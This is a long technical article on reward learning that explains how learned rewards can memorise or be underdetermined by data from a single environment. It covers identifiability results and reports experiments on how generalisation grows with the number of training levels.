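# Memorisation and generalisation when reward learning repeats one environment

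## What it means to memorise an environment instead of learning a preference

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants from their behaviour, or from their choices between examples of behaviour. They produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and a computer agent then trains to maximise the total. These methods are useful because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a formula based on the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often maximise the formula without doing what anyone wanted.

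Reward learning infers what a person wants from their behaviour in a particular environment. If every example comes from the same environment, the learned reward can depend on features of that environment, such as a floor plan, the order of a game's levels or the colour of a wall, rather than on what the person wants. It will still look correct as long as the environment stays the same.

### A maze with three goals

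*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) includes an experiment with a small maze that helps define the terms. The maze is a grid of squares with obstacles, three goal squares and some strips of lava. The reward is +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering lava. An expert who knows the rewards walks through the maze, and a learning algorithm that has the layout but not the rewards must infer them from the walk.

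The maze environment consists of states (which square the walker is on), actions (the possible moves) and a transition rule (where each move leads, given the obstacles). In an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, without the reward. Moving one obstacle changes the transition rule and so creates a second environment, even if the goals and the lava stay put. In games, each such layout is called a level, and software usually generates it from a number called the seed.

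A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. A policy is the rule the walker uses to pick a move on each square. The reward function here consists of the +1, the −1 and zero everywhere else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues set a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9^t. If the goals lie 4, 8 and 11 steps from the start and a run ends at the first goal reached, their discounted values at the start are 0.66, 0.43 and 0.31. The expert therefore always walks to the nearest goal, which is in the top right corner.

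### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with demonstrations and looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour would have been a good choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a good policy. IRL requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, list three standard ones, all of which treat the person as more or less optimal. One of them, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely without ruling out mistakes. IRL also requires a model of how actions change the environment, because a step to the left means one thing if a goal lies that way and another if the passage is a dead end. Skalse and Abate find that none of the three assumptions is robust to errors in this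 model or in the discount factor.

The other main method of reward learning uses comparisons, and it suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. Christiano and colleagues run three processes at the same time. An agent acts in the environment and trains on scores from a neural network called the reward model. People look at pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip in each pair. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit those choices. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

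The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the sum of the rewards over clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Suppose one clip from the maze ends on a goal (total reward +1), another wanders in a corridor (0) and a third steps into lava (−1). The model predicts that people choose the goal over the corridor with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the goal over the lava with probability 0.88. For two corridor clips, the probability is 0.5. Training infers the rewards from people's choices, so if they pick the goal over the lava 88% of the time, the best-fitting rewards differ by about 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

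The formula depends only on the difference in reward between clips. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length, so comparisons don't determine the zero point. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), also treats the scale as arbitrary and periodically resets the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. This sort of ambiguity is mostly harmless, and it matters here only when it changes what an agent does.

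### Where the repetition comes from

Much of the early work on reward learning used Atari games, which were already the standard test for game-playing agents. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick) points out that these games repeat the same levels in the same order. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) also describes the emulator behind these experiments as fully deterministic, meaning that every game starts in the same state and the same button presses always lead to the same outcome.

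To test how far memory alone could go, they used a program named the Brute, which records every history it has tried and replays the best one. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent. When they made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, the Brute fell to 308, while DQN scored 3,123. This is only partly reassuring about DQN, because repeating actions disrupts timing but leaves the levels unchanged. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained neural-network agents on a fixed sequence of levels in other games and then shuffled the sequence. The agents had become competent on the first several levels but had learned almost nothing that carried over to the shuffled sequence. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement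 Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call set-ups with identical training and testing "singleton environments" and describe them as the field's traditional focus.

When a robot's training data comes from a single environment, the reason is usually convenience. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot whose owner steers it through the chores for a few hours, in one room and at one time of day. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study with more than 15,000 real-world robot runs, suggests that more hours in that room would not help much. Its robots copied human demonstrations directly, without learning a reward. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, whereas adding new environments kept improving performance in unseen ones. In a later summary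 of such work, *HubEgo-100K* (2026) gives the score for pouring water as 0.14 with one training environment and 0.74 with sixteen. In *π0.5* (2025), a household robot's performance also generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, though less steeply.

Something similar happens with language models when training samples thousands of answers to one prompt, because the prompt is then the repeated environment, like the maze.

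### Three failures that look alike

In the training maze, all of the following produce an agent that walks straight to the top right goal.

Memorisation is success that depends on details of the training environment and disappears when those details change. The simplest case is a policy that stores the expert's four moves and replays them regardless of its surroundings. Starting the policy one square to the left or placing an obstacle on its route is enough to expose this. Toyer and colleagues include a similar test in their benchmark, called Jitter, which shifts the robot and the objects by up to 5% of the possible range. They treat failure on it as a sign of severe overfitting, such as a memorised sequence of actions.

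Underdetermination occurs when several different rewards fit all the data that the training environment could ever yield, so even a flawless learner would face it. However many times the expert walks to the top right, its behaviour fits both a reward of +1 on all three goals and a reward of +1 on the top right goal and zero on the others. The goal 8 steps away could also be worth 1.5, because 1.5 × 0.43 is 0.65, slightly less than the 0.66 on offer nearby. The expert would turn around only if that goal were worth more than about 1.52. This bound depends on the expert's patience and drops to 1.04 with a discount factor of 0.99, so a wrong guess about the discount factor would give the wrong bound. If no shortcut runs through the lava, the walks also fit a lava reward of either −1 or zero. The feasible reward set contains all the rewards that remain consistent with the feedback so far. Walling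 off the top right goal and watching where the expert goes instead would shrink this set.

How ambiguous the reward remains depends on the kind of feedback. A person comparing clips could be shown a run that ends at a distant goal, and would say that it is better than wandering in a corridor. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons narrow the feasible set of rewards further than unlimited demonstrations do. It also proves that unlimited feedback from one environment can still leave the reward ambiguous. For example, if every goal in the maze is green and nothing else is, no comparison of runs in that maze can distinguish a preference for goals from a preference for green.

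An agent has learned the wrong goal when it competently pursues an aim that fits the training environment but differs from what the person meant. Suppose the agent has learned to go to the top right corner. Unlike the policy with four stored moves, it can handle a new starting square or an extra obstacle, so it passes the checks that catch memorisation. The error shows only when someone moves the goal out of the corner, because the agent still takes an efficient route to the corner, which is now empty.

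Underdetermined data make this outcome likely but not inevitable. With the same poor data, a learner could avoid adopting a wrong goal by keeping track of every reward function in the feasible set and asking for help when they disagree. A learner can also adopt a wrong goal when a few cases in the data rule it out, if training gives those cases too little weight. Distinguishing stored moves from underdetermined data matters in practice because a better algorithm may fix stored moves but cannot supply evidence that nobody collected.

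### Held-out trajectories and held-out environments

The usual guard against overfitting is to test on held-out data. For each of their reward networks, Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and adjusted the training to keep the error on that part between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the rest. This helps protect against fitting the quirks of particular clips or the mistakes of particular raters, but the held-out clips came from the same game as the training clips.

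For underdetermination and wrong goals, such a test has no force. Take one more expert walk from the same maze as the held-out trajectory. The reward with three goals predicts a walk to the top right, and so do the reward with one goal and the rule "go to the corner". When two rewards give every trajectory in an environment the same probability, any trajectory from it favours them equally. The likelihood ratio is 1 for each walk, and a million walks multiply to 1. (An expert who blundered now and then would leak a little information, since the odds of drifting towards a distant goal depend on what that goal is worth. The expert in the maze does not blunder.)

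A model can predict behaviour well and still be badly wrong about the goal, even when the data partly distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. Similarly, in the robot study, the error in predicting actions on a validation set often did not correlate with how well the robot did in the real world.

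A held-out environment may distinguish between the candidate rewards if it differs from the training maze in the right way. A new maze in which the top right goal is still the nearest gives the same result as before, however much else has changed. If the new maze closes off that goal and leaves the one 8 steps away open, the candidates lead to different behaviour. The natural measure is held-out regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one in environments not used for training. An agent that plans with the true reward collects 0.43 in the new maze. An agent that plans with the one-goal reward can't reach anything it values, so it stays where it is and collects zero. Its regret is therefore 0.43, compared with zero in the original maze.

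### Memorisation in the policy and in the reward

A system trained by reward learning contains two learned objects, a policy and a reward model, and either can memorise without the other. The policy may store its four moves while the reward model scores every goal and every lava square correctly. In that case, a new policy trained on the same reward in the new maze will find its way. Training a new policy does not help when the reward model is the part that memorised. Suppose the reward model is accurate along the expert's route but close to arbitrary elsewhere, and gives a high score to a lava square that no training clip showed. The agent trained alongside this reward model stays on the route and never reaches that square. A new agent starts by moving at random, comes across the lava square and learns to stay there.

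In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) produced failures of this type by relearning, that is, freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. In one simulated running task, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparison improved that agent but made the reward worse for training new agents. They suspect that the comparisons came to show almost nothing but good running, so the reward model had little basis for scoring an untrained agent's flailing. Their tasks were simple and used synthetic preferences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

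A reward model can learn something quite crude instead of the task. In an informal and unfinished project, Makiievskyi and colleagues plotted the scores of reward models trained on ranked recordings of play. The scores started low and rose during each run, almost regardless of what happened on the screen. They guessed that the models were using the background images to estimate how much time had passed. Survival and success often go together in games, so elapsed time can rank recordings fairly well, but rewarding it would give a new agent no reason to do anything except last longer.

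McKinney and colleagues concede that this may not matter to someone who only wants a passable policy for the exact training environment, since that person can keep the agent and discard the reward. It matters whenever the reward is reused, for instance to train a stronger algorithm, a robot with a different body, or an agent for another building. The new agent inherits none of the old one's behaviour and has only the reward to guide it, including in places where the old agent never went.

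## What theory says more data from one environment can settle

When a learned reward fails in a new building or game, collecting more demonstrations or comparisons from the old one eventually stops helping, for two reasons. The first is that the reward may be underdetermined. If the right reward and a wrong one rank the options the same way in every choice the old environment offers, no amount of data from it can tell them apart. The second reason is statistical, since a thousand runs through one building all share that building's peculiarities and so reveal much less about buildings in general than a thousand runs through different buildings would.

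### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified all the reward functions that perfectly explain an expert's behaviour, meaning those under which the expert's policy is optimal. These rewards are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. In every state, the expert's action must be at least as good as each alternative, counting both immediate and later rewards.

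Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with the observed behaviour. Someone who gains nothing from any outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever they do is optimal. Observing the person in more environments doesn't rule out this reward, because it fits their behaviour there too. The reward's scale and zero point also remain undetermined.

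Amin and Singh regard this sort of ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and they rule out the zero reward by assuming that the person cares about something. They worry more about pairs of rewards that both fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They tested how large this problem can be in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner saw the expert's complete policy, so there was no sampling error. The best of the many estimates they tried from a single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

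A less obvious ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s a number P(s), its potential, and add

γP(s′) − P(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same. To see why, put a potential of 1 on one square of a maze and zero on all the others, with a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping onto the square now pays an extra 0.9, and stepping off costs an extra 1. But the cost comes one step later, so at the moment of stepping on it weighs only 0.9, and the two cancel. Over a long run everything cancels except the potential of the starting square, which the walker cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from changes of scale and zero point, any other transformation can change the best policy in some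 environment.

Shaping is harmless in every environment as long as the bonus depends on the squares that the walker leaves and enters. It becomes dangerous when the reward depends on a square and an action. Suppose that in the training maze a step to the right from square X leads to the square with the potential. A reward of 0.9 for "moving right from X" then has the same effect as the bonus for entering that square, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching behaviour in this maze. Now put a wall to the right of X. The walker bumps into it, stays on X and collects 0.9 again at every attempt, but never incurs the penalty for leaving the square with the potential. The discounted total is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If a goal is worth 1, a new agent trained on this reward will keep walking into the wall instead of going to the goal.

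How many rewards of this kind are there? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer for an expert who randomises, much as under Boltzmann rationality, and so gives away more than a flawless one. Cao and colleagues also let the observer know all the frequencies exactly, as if from unlimited data. Even so, one can pick any function v from states to numbers, and there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the total that the expert expects from state s onwards:

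r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the frequency of action a in state s, λ measures how much the expert randomises, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum is over all states s′.

In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The frequencies of the four moves on each square add up to 1, so behaviour supplies 300 independent facts and leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each square. More demonstrations make the 300 facts more precise but don't determine the other 100 numbers. The formula also contains T, the transition rule of the training maze, so the layout of the maze's walls affects a reward that was supposed to describe a person's wishes.

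### The single-environment theorem

The theorem of Larian and colleagues on unlimited feedback covers comparisons as well as demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write F(A) for the list of feature totals along trajectory A, and w for the list of weights, so that the trajectory's total reward is the dot product w·F(A). If a person who makes no mistakes prefers A to B, the weights must satisfy

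w·(F(A) − F(B)) ≥ 0.

This inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The feasible reward set is the intersection of all these half-spaces. With two features it is a wedge, and with more it is a cone whose tip is the zero reward. A comparison between A and B can cut the cone only along the boundary that F(A) − F(B) defines, and the environment limits which differences can occur.

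Suppose a reward has three features: goals reached, lava squares entered and steps taken. The true weights are (10, −5, −1), with no discounting for simplicity. In environment 1, walls enclose the lava, so no trajectory enters it and the lava weight never affects a score. The weights (10, +5, −1), which reward entering lava, therefore give every trajectory the same score as the true weights. However many times a person compared every pair of trajectories, the answers would fit both sets of weights equally well.

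In environment 2, a route of 4 steps crosses one lava square, and a safe route takes 8 steps.

| | Short route through lava | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (10, −5, −1) | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Wrong weights (10, +5, −1) | 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The person prefers the safe route and the wrong weights predict the opposite, so a single comparison is enough to reveal the error. But it does not determine the size of the lava penalty. With a step cost of 1, a preference for a detour of 4 extra steps shows only that the lava weight is below −4, which leaves both −4.5 and −500 in the feasible set. In a third environment where the detour took 6 extra steps, the person would cross the lava, because crossing would score 1 and the detour 0. That choice would put the weight between −6 and −4.

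The general theorem concerns two environments with the same features and the same true weights w. Let V₁ be the span of the feature differences between trajectories in environment 1, meaning every vector that one can build by adding and rescaling those differences. If environment 2 contains a feature difference outside V₁, then one can construct a wrong weight vector that fits all the feedback environment 1 could ever yield but misranks a pair of trajectories in environment 2.

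1. Take a difference z that occurs in environment 2 and lies outside V₁, and subtract its projection onto V₁. The remainder, u, is not zero and is perpendicular to every difference in environment 1. In the lava example, all differences in environment 1 have a zero in the lava position, so u points along the lava axis, as (0, 1, 0) does.
2. Add any multiple of u to the true weights. For every difference D in environment 1, (w + εu)·D = w·D + ε(u·D) = w·D, because u·D = 0. No comparison there can detect the change.
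3. Since u is not perpendicular to everything in environment 2, some pair of trajectories there has a difference D′ with u·D′ ≠ 0. Subtract the worse trajectory from the better one, so that w·D′ ≥ 0, and choose the sign of u so that u·D′ < 0. For the safe route minus the short one, D′ = (0, −1, 4) and u·D′ = −1.
4. Choose ε larger than w·D′/|u·D′|. Then (w + εu)·D′ < 0, so the altered weights rank the worse trajectory higher. In the example w·D′ = 5 − 4 = 1, so any ε above 1 will do. The wrong weights in the table have ε = 10.

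The same construction applies to the earlier maze with the green goals. The number of goals reached always equals the number of green squares visited, so the totals for any two paths differ by a multiple of (1, 1). The direction (−1, 1) is perpendicular to all these differences, and adding it to the true weights (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which rewards only green squares. One maze with a blue goal and a green dead end would distinguish the two sets of weights.

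The theorem applies only if environment 2 contains a difference that environment 1 lacks, so it doesn't cover a single environment with enough variety. The two routes that the wrong weights misrank may also both be bad ones that no sensible agent would take, and then the best policy in environment 2 doesn't change. So an ambiguous reward doesn't guarantee held-out regret. To see how common the ambiguity is, Larian and colleagues computed the feasible set for 200 random layouts of a tiny grid with two kinds of cell, using all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, while others left much of the weight space feasible.

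Neural reward models can respond to almost any pattern in an image, not just a short list of known features. This probably adds directions that one environment leaves untested. But training does not pick a reward from the feasible set at random, and the theorem does not predict which one a network will learn.

The assumption of error-free feedback also matters, because more data can make a learner's conclusions worse if its model of the person is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about and puts it off until the last day. Although the data are accurate, each extra day of waiting moves a learner that models her as rational apart from random slips further from the truth, and after six days it is very confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

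### What different kinds of feedback add

Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback. A demonstration shows that the best trajectory is at least as good as any other from the same start. A correction replaces an agent's trajectory with a better one from the same start. An emergency stop shows that halting was better than carrying on, so it gives information only about features the agent met along that trajectory. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, including two poor ones or two that start in different places.

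Unlimited comparisons leave the smallest feasible set of rewards because the inequalities from demonstrations, corrections and stops are all special cases of those from comparisons. Any reward that satisfies every comparison therefore satisfies the rest. The set is strictly smaller than the one left by another kind of feedback only if at least one ranking does not follow from that feedback. Rankings of two suboptimal routes will often meet this condition.

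The ranking of feedback types changes when feedback is scarce. One demonstration shows that the expert chose its move over every alternative at each square along the path, so it supplies many inequalities, whereas a comparison supplies one. In a small grid, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of each kind and repeated this 100 times. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of pieces. Comparisons came close only at 15 or more, and corrections and stops levelled off with much of the ambiguity remaining.

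### When other environments identify the reward

The formula of Cao and colleagues has free numbers because behaviour depends on both the immediate reward for an action and the value of the state it leads to. A second expert with the same reward can separate the two if that expert has a different discount factor or acts in an environment with different transitions. A patient and an impatient person weigh an immediate reward equally but a distant one differently, so a difference in their behaviour is evidence about which part of an action's value is immediate and which part comes later.

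Each expert's behaviour gives a formula for the same reward, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With 100 squares and four moves, this gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, which are the values of each square to each expert. If the equations determine these values up to a constant, the reward is also known up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing, but they give no practical way to check whether a pair has this property.

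Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check the condition by calculation. They arrange the two sets of transition probabilities and the two discount factors in one matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent columns. For |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The matrix does not depend on what the experts do, so a designer who knows the transitions could find out whether a planned pair of environments would be enough before recruiting anyone.

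Modest changes can be enough to pass the test. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues replaced the chosen move with a random step 40% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in the other. The pair passed with the same discount factor in both, and one environment with two different discount factors also passed.

Meeting the rank condition in theory is easier than recovering a reward from real data. The rank is sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues provide a safety margin for estimated probabilities. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations only just have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Both papers also rely on an expert who randomises in a known way, so the expert's choices reveal how strong each preference is. An expert who never errs reveals only which option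 is better, and identifying the rewards then requires a series of environments with different trade-offs, such as the detours of 4 and 6 steps.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which nobody's actions affect. If people receive a reward of 5 for every windy day, they receive it whatever they do, so it cannot be inferred from their behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state contains a variable like this, even if the weather follows different patterns in different places. The ambiguity is harmless here, so they ask the more useful question of when every reward that fits the experts seen so far produces the best policy in a given new environment.

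According to Rolland and colleagues, the observed experts provide enough information to act optimally in a new environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. A second rank calculation tests this condition. On a windy grid with 400 states, experts under four different wind distributions were enough to act optimally under any other distribution, although the reward itself remained ambiguous. Their other example is a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two environments with small fluctuations gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet every reward that fitted them also gave the right decisions when the fluctuations were more than ten times larger. When the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales, the same two environments identified it exactly.

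Kleine Buening and colleagues have a similar result for a learner that assigns probabilities to possible rewards. If each environment in some set has a policy with zero expected regret under those probabilities, then the average of the rewards the learner still considers possible yields an optimal policy in all of those environments. A robot's designer needs only optimal policies for the buildings where the robot will work, and can do without the exact reward.

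One environment is sometimes enough. Cao and colleagues study an expert whose behaviour changes as a deadline approaches, which supplies some of the variety that a second discount factor would. The reward must not change over time, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the data must show how the expert's choices shift from step to step. For example, a deadline of d + 1 steps identifies the reward in a maze up to a constant if moves always succeed, the walker can stand still on the starting square, and every square lies within d moves of it. Repeating the same decision problem leaves the ambiguity in place, but a single building can contain many different decision problems.

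### Learning from a series of tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) ask in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how many mistakes an assistant must make before it has learned what a person wants. The assistant faces a series of tasks. The reward in each task has a known part, such as success at parking a car, and a hidden part that is the same every time, such as courtesy to other drivers. The assistant proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the assistant has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

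The setting's assumptions make learning easier for the assistant. The assistant knows the transitions in every task, all tasks share one finite set of states and actions, and the hidden reward of each state lies between −1 and 1. The person notices every mistake and demonstrates perfectly.

If the assistant can design the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is now the permitted error in the reward. From every square, the person can either stay there for good or move to a reference square worth zero. The assistant adds a known bonus or penalty to each square's hidden reward. If the person stays, the total is at least zero, and if the person leaves, it is at most zero. Each demonstration therefore halves the range of possible rewards for every square at once, and seven demonstrations determine every hidden reward to within 0.01.

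In this design only the known payments change, never the transitions, so the experimenter can identify the reward within a single environment. Amin and Singh's earlier paper reaches a similar guarantee without payments, by changing the transitions. After finding the best and worst squares, the experimenter offers the person a choice between staying on a third square and a gamble between those two, and then adjusts the odds.

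More often, the assistant cannot choose its tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues describe an assistant that keeps all the rewards it has not ruled out inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the d unknown values. It acts as if the reward at the centre were the true one. Each mistake reveals a half-space that must contain the true reward. The boundary of that half-space passes through the centre, so the assistant can fit a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the assistant makes at most about d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where ε is the tolerance, however many tasks there are. With ten unknown values and a tolerance of 0.1, the explicit formula gives a limit of roughly 1,065 mistakes. That is a worst case, but Amin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε).

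An assistant can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If it faces the same task every day, it errs at most once, then copies the demonstration and learns nothing more. Amin and colleagues can guarantee that the assistant has found the true reward only when no possible task could make it err again.

### A thousand trajectories from one building

The identification results mostly assume that the observer knows the expert's behaviour perfectly. Real data are finite, which introduces the second reason why repetition stops helping. This reason would apply even if every environment offered all the right choices.

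Suppose the designer of a delivery robot wants to know how long a detour people will take, on average across buildings, to keep off a wet floor. Every building has its peculiarities. Wide corridors make detours easy, for instance, and this shifts all the measurements from that building in the same direction. Let A be the variance of these shifts between buildings, and B the variance between runs within a building. The designer picks n buildings at random and records m runs in each. The average for one building has variance A + B/m, and averaging over n independent buildings divides this by n:

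variance of the estimated mean = A/n + B/(nm).

With A = B = 1, here are three ways to spend 1,000 trajectories. The typical error is the square root of the variance.

| Environments (n) | Trajectories in each (m) | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 + 0.001 = 1.001 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 | 0.04 |

The second term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of trajectories, so all the improvement comes from the first term. In a single building, the variance cannot fall below 1, even after a million runs.

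If the designer treated the 1,000 runs in that building as independent, they would calculate a typical error of about 0.03, when the real figure is about 1. They could not detect the mistake from the data, because measurements from one building contain no information about how much buildings differ.

A new environment usually costs more than another trajectory in an old one, so it can be better to collect several trajectories in each. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest variance when m is the square root of (B/A) × (cost of adding an environment ÷ cost of a trajectory). If setting up in another building costs as much as 100 trajectories and A = B, the best plan is to collect ten trajectories in each building.

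This calculation illustrates the point but is not a theorem about neural networks. A reward model does much more than estimate one average, and its errors may not shrink at the same rate. It may ignore a building's peculiarities, or it may rely on them in ways that no variance formula describes. But the pattern matches the robot experiments in which extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping, while demonstrations in new rooms kept helping.

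Adding environments directly reduces the sampling problem, but it resolves underdetermination only if the new environments test what the earlier ones left open. A thousand mazes with the lava behind walls would reduce the variance to 0.002 without showing whether the person minds lava. One maze with a shortcut through the lava would settle that. If 5% of mazes have such a shortcut, a random sample of ten will contain none about 60% of the time, and a sample of a hundred will contain none about 0.6% of the time. Someone who already suspects that lava matters can build a maze with a shortcut on the first attempt.

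## Experiments with a known reward: policies trained on few or many levels

Researchers can leave out reward learning to see how much memorisation happens in the policy alone. They train the agent on the game's own score, which is correct in every level, and vary only the number of training levels. They then test the agent on new levels. If it fails there, a mistaken reward can't be the reason.

Because the agent has the correct reward throughout training, its score on new levels doesn't show whether a learned reward would have worked there. A low score may only mean that the policy memorised its training levels, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

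Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020. The networks were small by today's standards, so the pattern in the results matters more than the exact level counts.

### From one level to many

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a simple version of the dungeons in *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to grab a key and leave through a door without dying. Agents trained on one human-designed level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level. On the four other human-designed levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of the four they did worse than an agent that acted at random. Training on four levels instead of one raised the average on the fifth to only 1.91.

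Justesen and colleagues then used software to generate a new level for every run, with the difficulty rising as the agent improved. After 100 million steps, the agents averaged 4.51 out of 6.87 on unseen generated levels of the hardest kind, but between 0.88 and 3.74 on the human-designed ones. In a version of *Frogger*, agents trained the same way won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed levels. The agents had learned more than a single level, but what they learned applied mainly to the kind of levels the generator tends to produce.

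In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) varied the number of training levels from 10 to 10,000. Their simplest mazes were otherwise empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares containing five objects. Two objects were worth +1 each, two were worth −1 each, and the fifth, a key, was worth 0.1 and ended the run. The best possible total was therefore 2.1. An agent that didn't take the key within 200 steps lost a point.

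They also ran a version in which memorising was the only way to do well. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept those signs whenever the maze was repeated. A red diamond might give a positive reward in one maze and a negative reward in the next, and nothing about the diamond itself would show which. The test mazes kept the normal rewards. The table gives the average scores of the three best training runs.

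| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random signs: training | Random signs: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, but the scores on new mazes ranged from −0.1 to 2.1. The gap between training and new mazes closed between 1,000 and 10,000 training mazes. In harder mazes with long tunnels, 1,000 were not enough.

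The random signs show how much these networks could store. A thousand mazes contain about 5,000 random signs, and the agents fitted them almost perfectly. The training score dropped only at 10,000 mazes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, which resembles a reward with some errors, by flipping only 20% of the signs. Agents with 1,000 training mazes scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 on new mazes. With 10,000 mazes, they scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on new ones. This is probably because the network could memorise the errors in 1,000 mazes but not in 10,000, so with 10,000 it learned the rule that held in most of them. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar tests on simulated physical tasks. As the share of random rewards rose, agents stopped generalising to the test set but could still memorise the training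 set perfectly.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game named CoinRun to measure this kind of failure. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A seed determines each level, so the supply is practically unlimited. They trained two types of network for 256 million steps each, with these results (percentage of levels solved):

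| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
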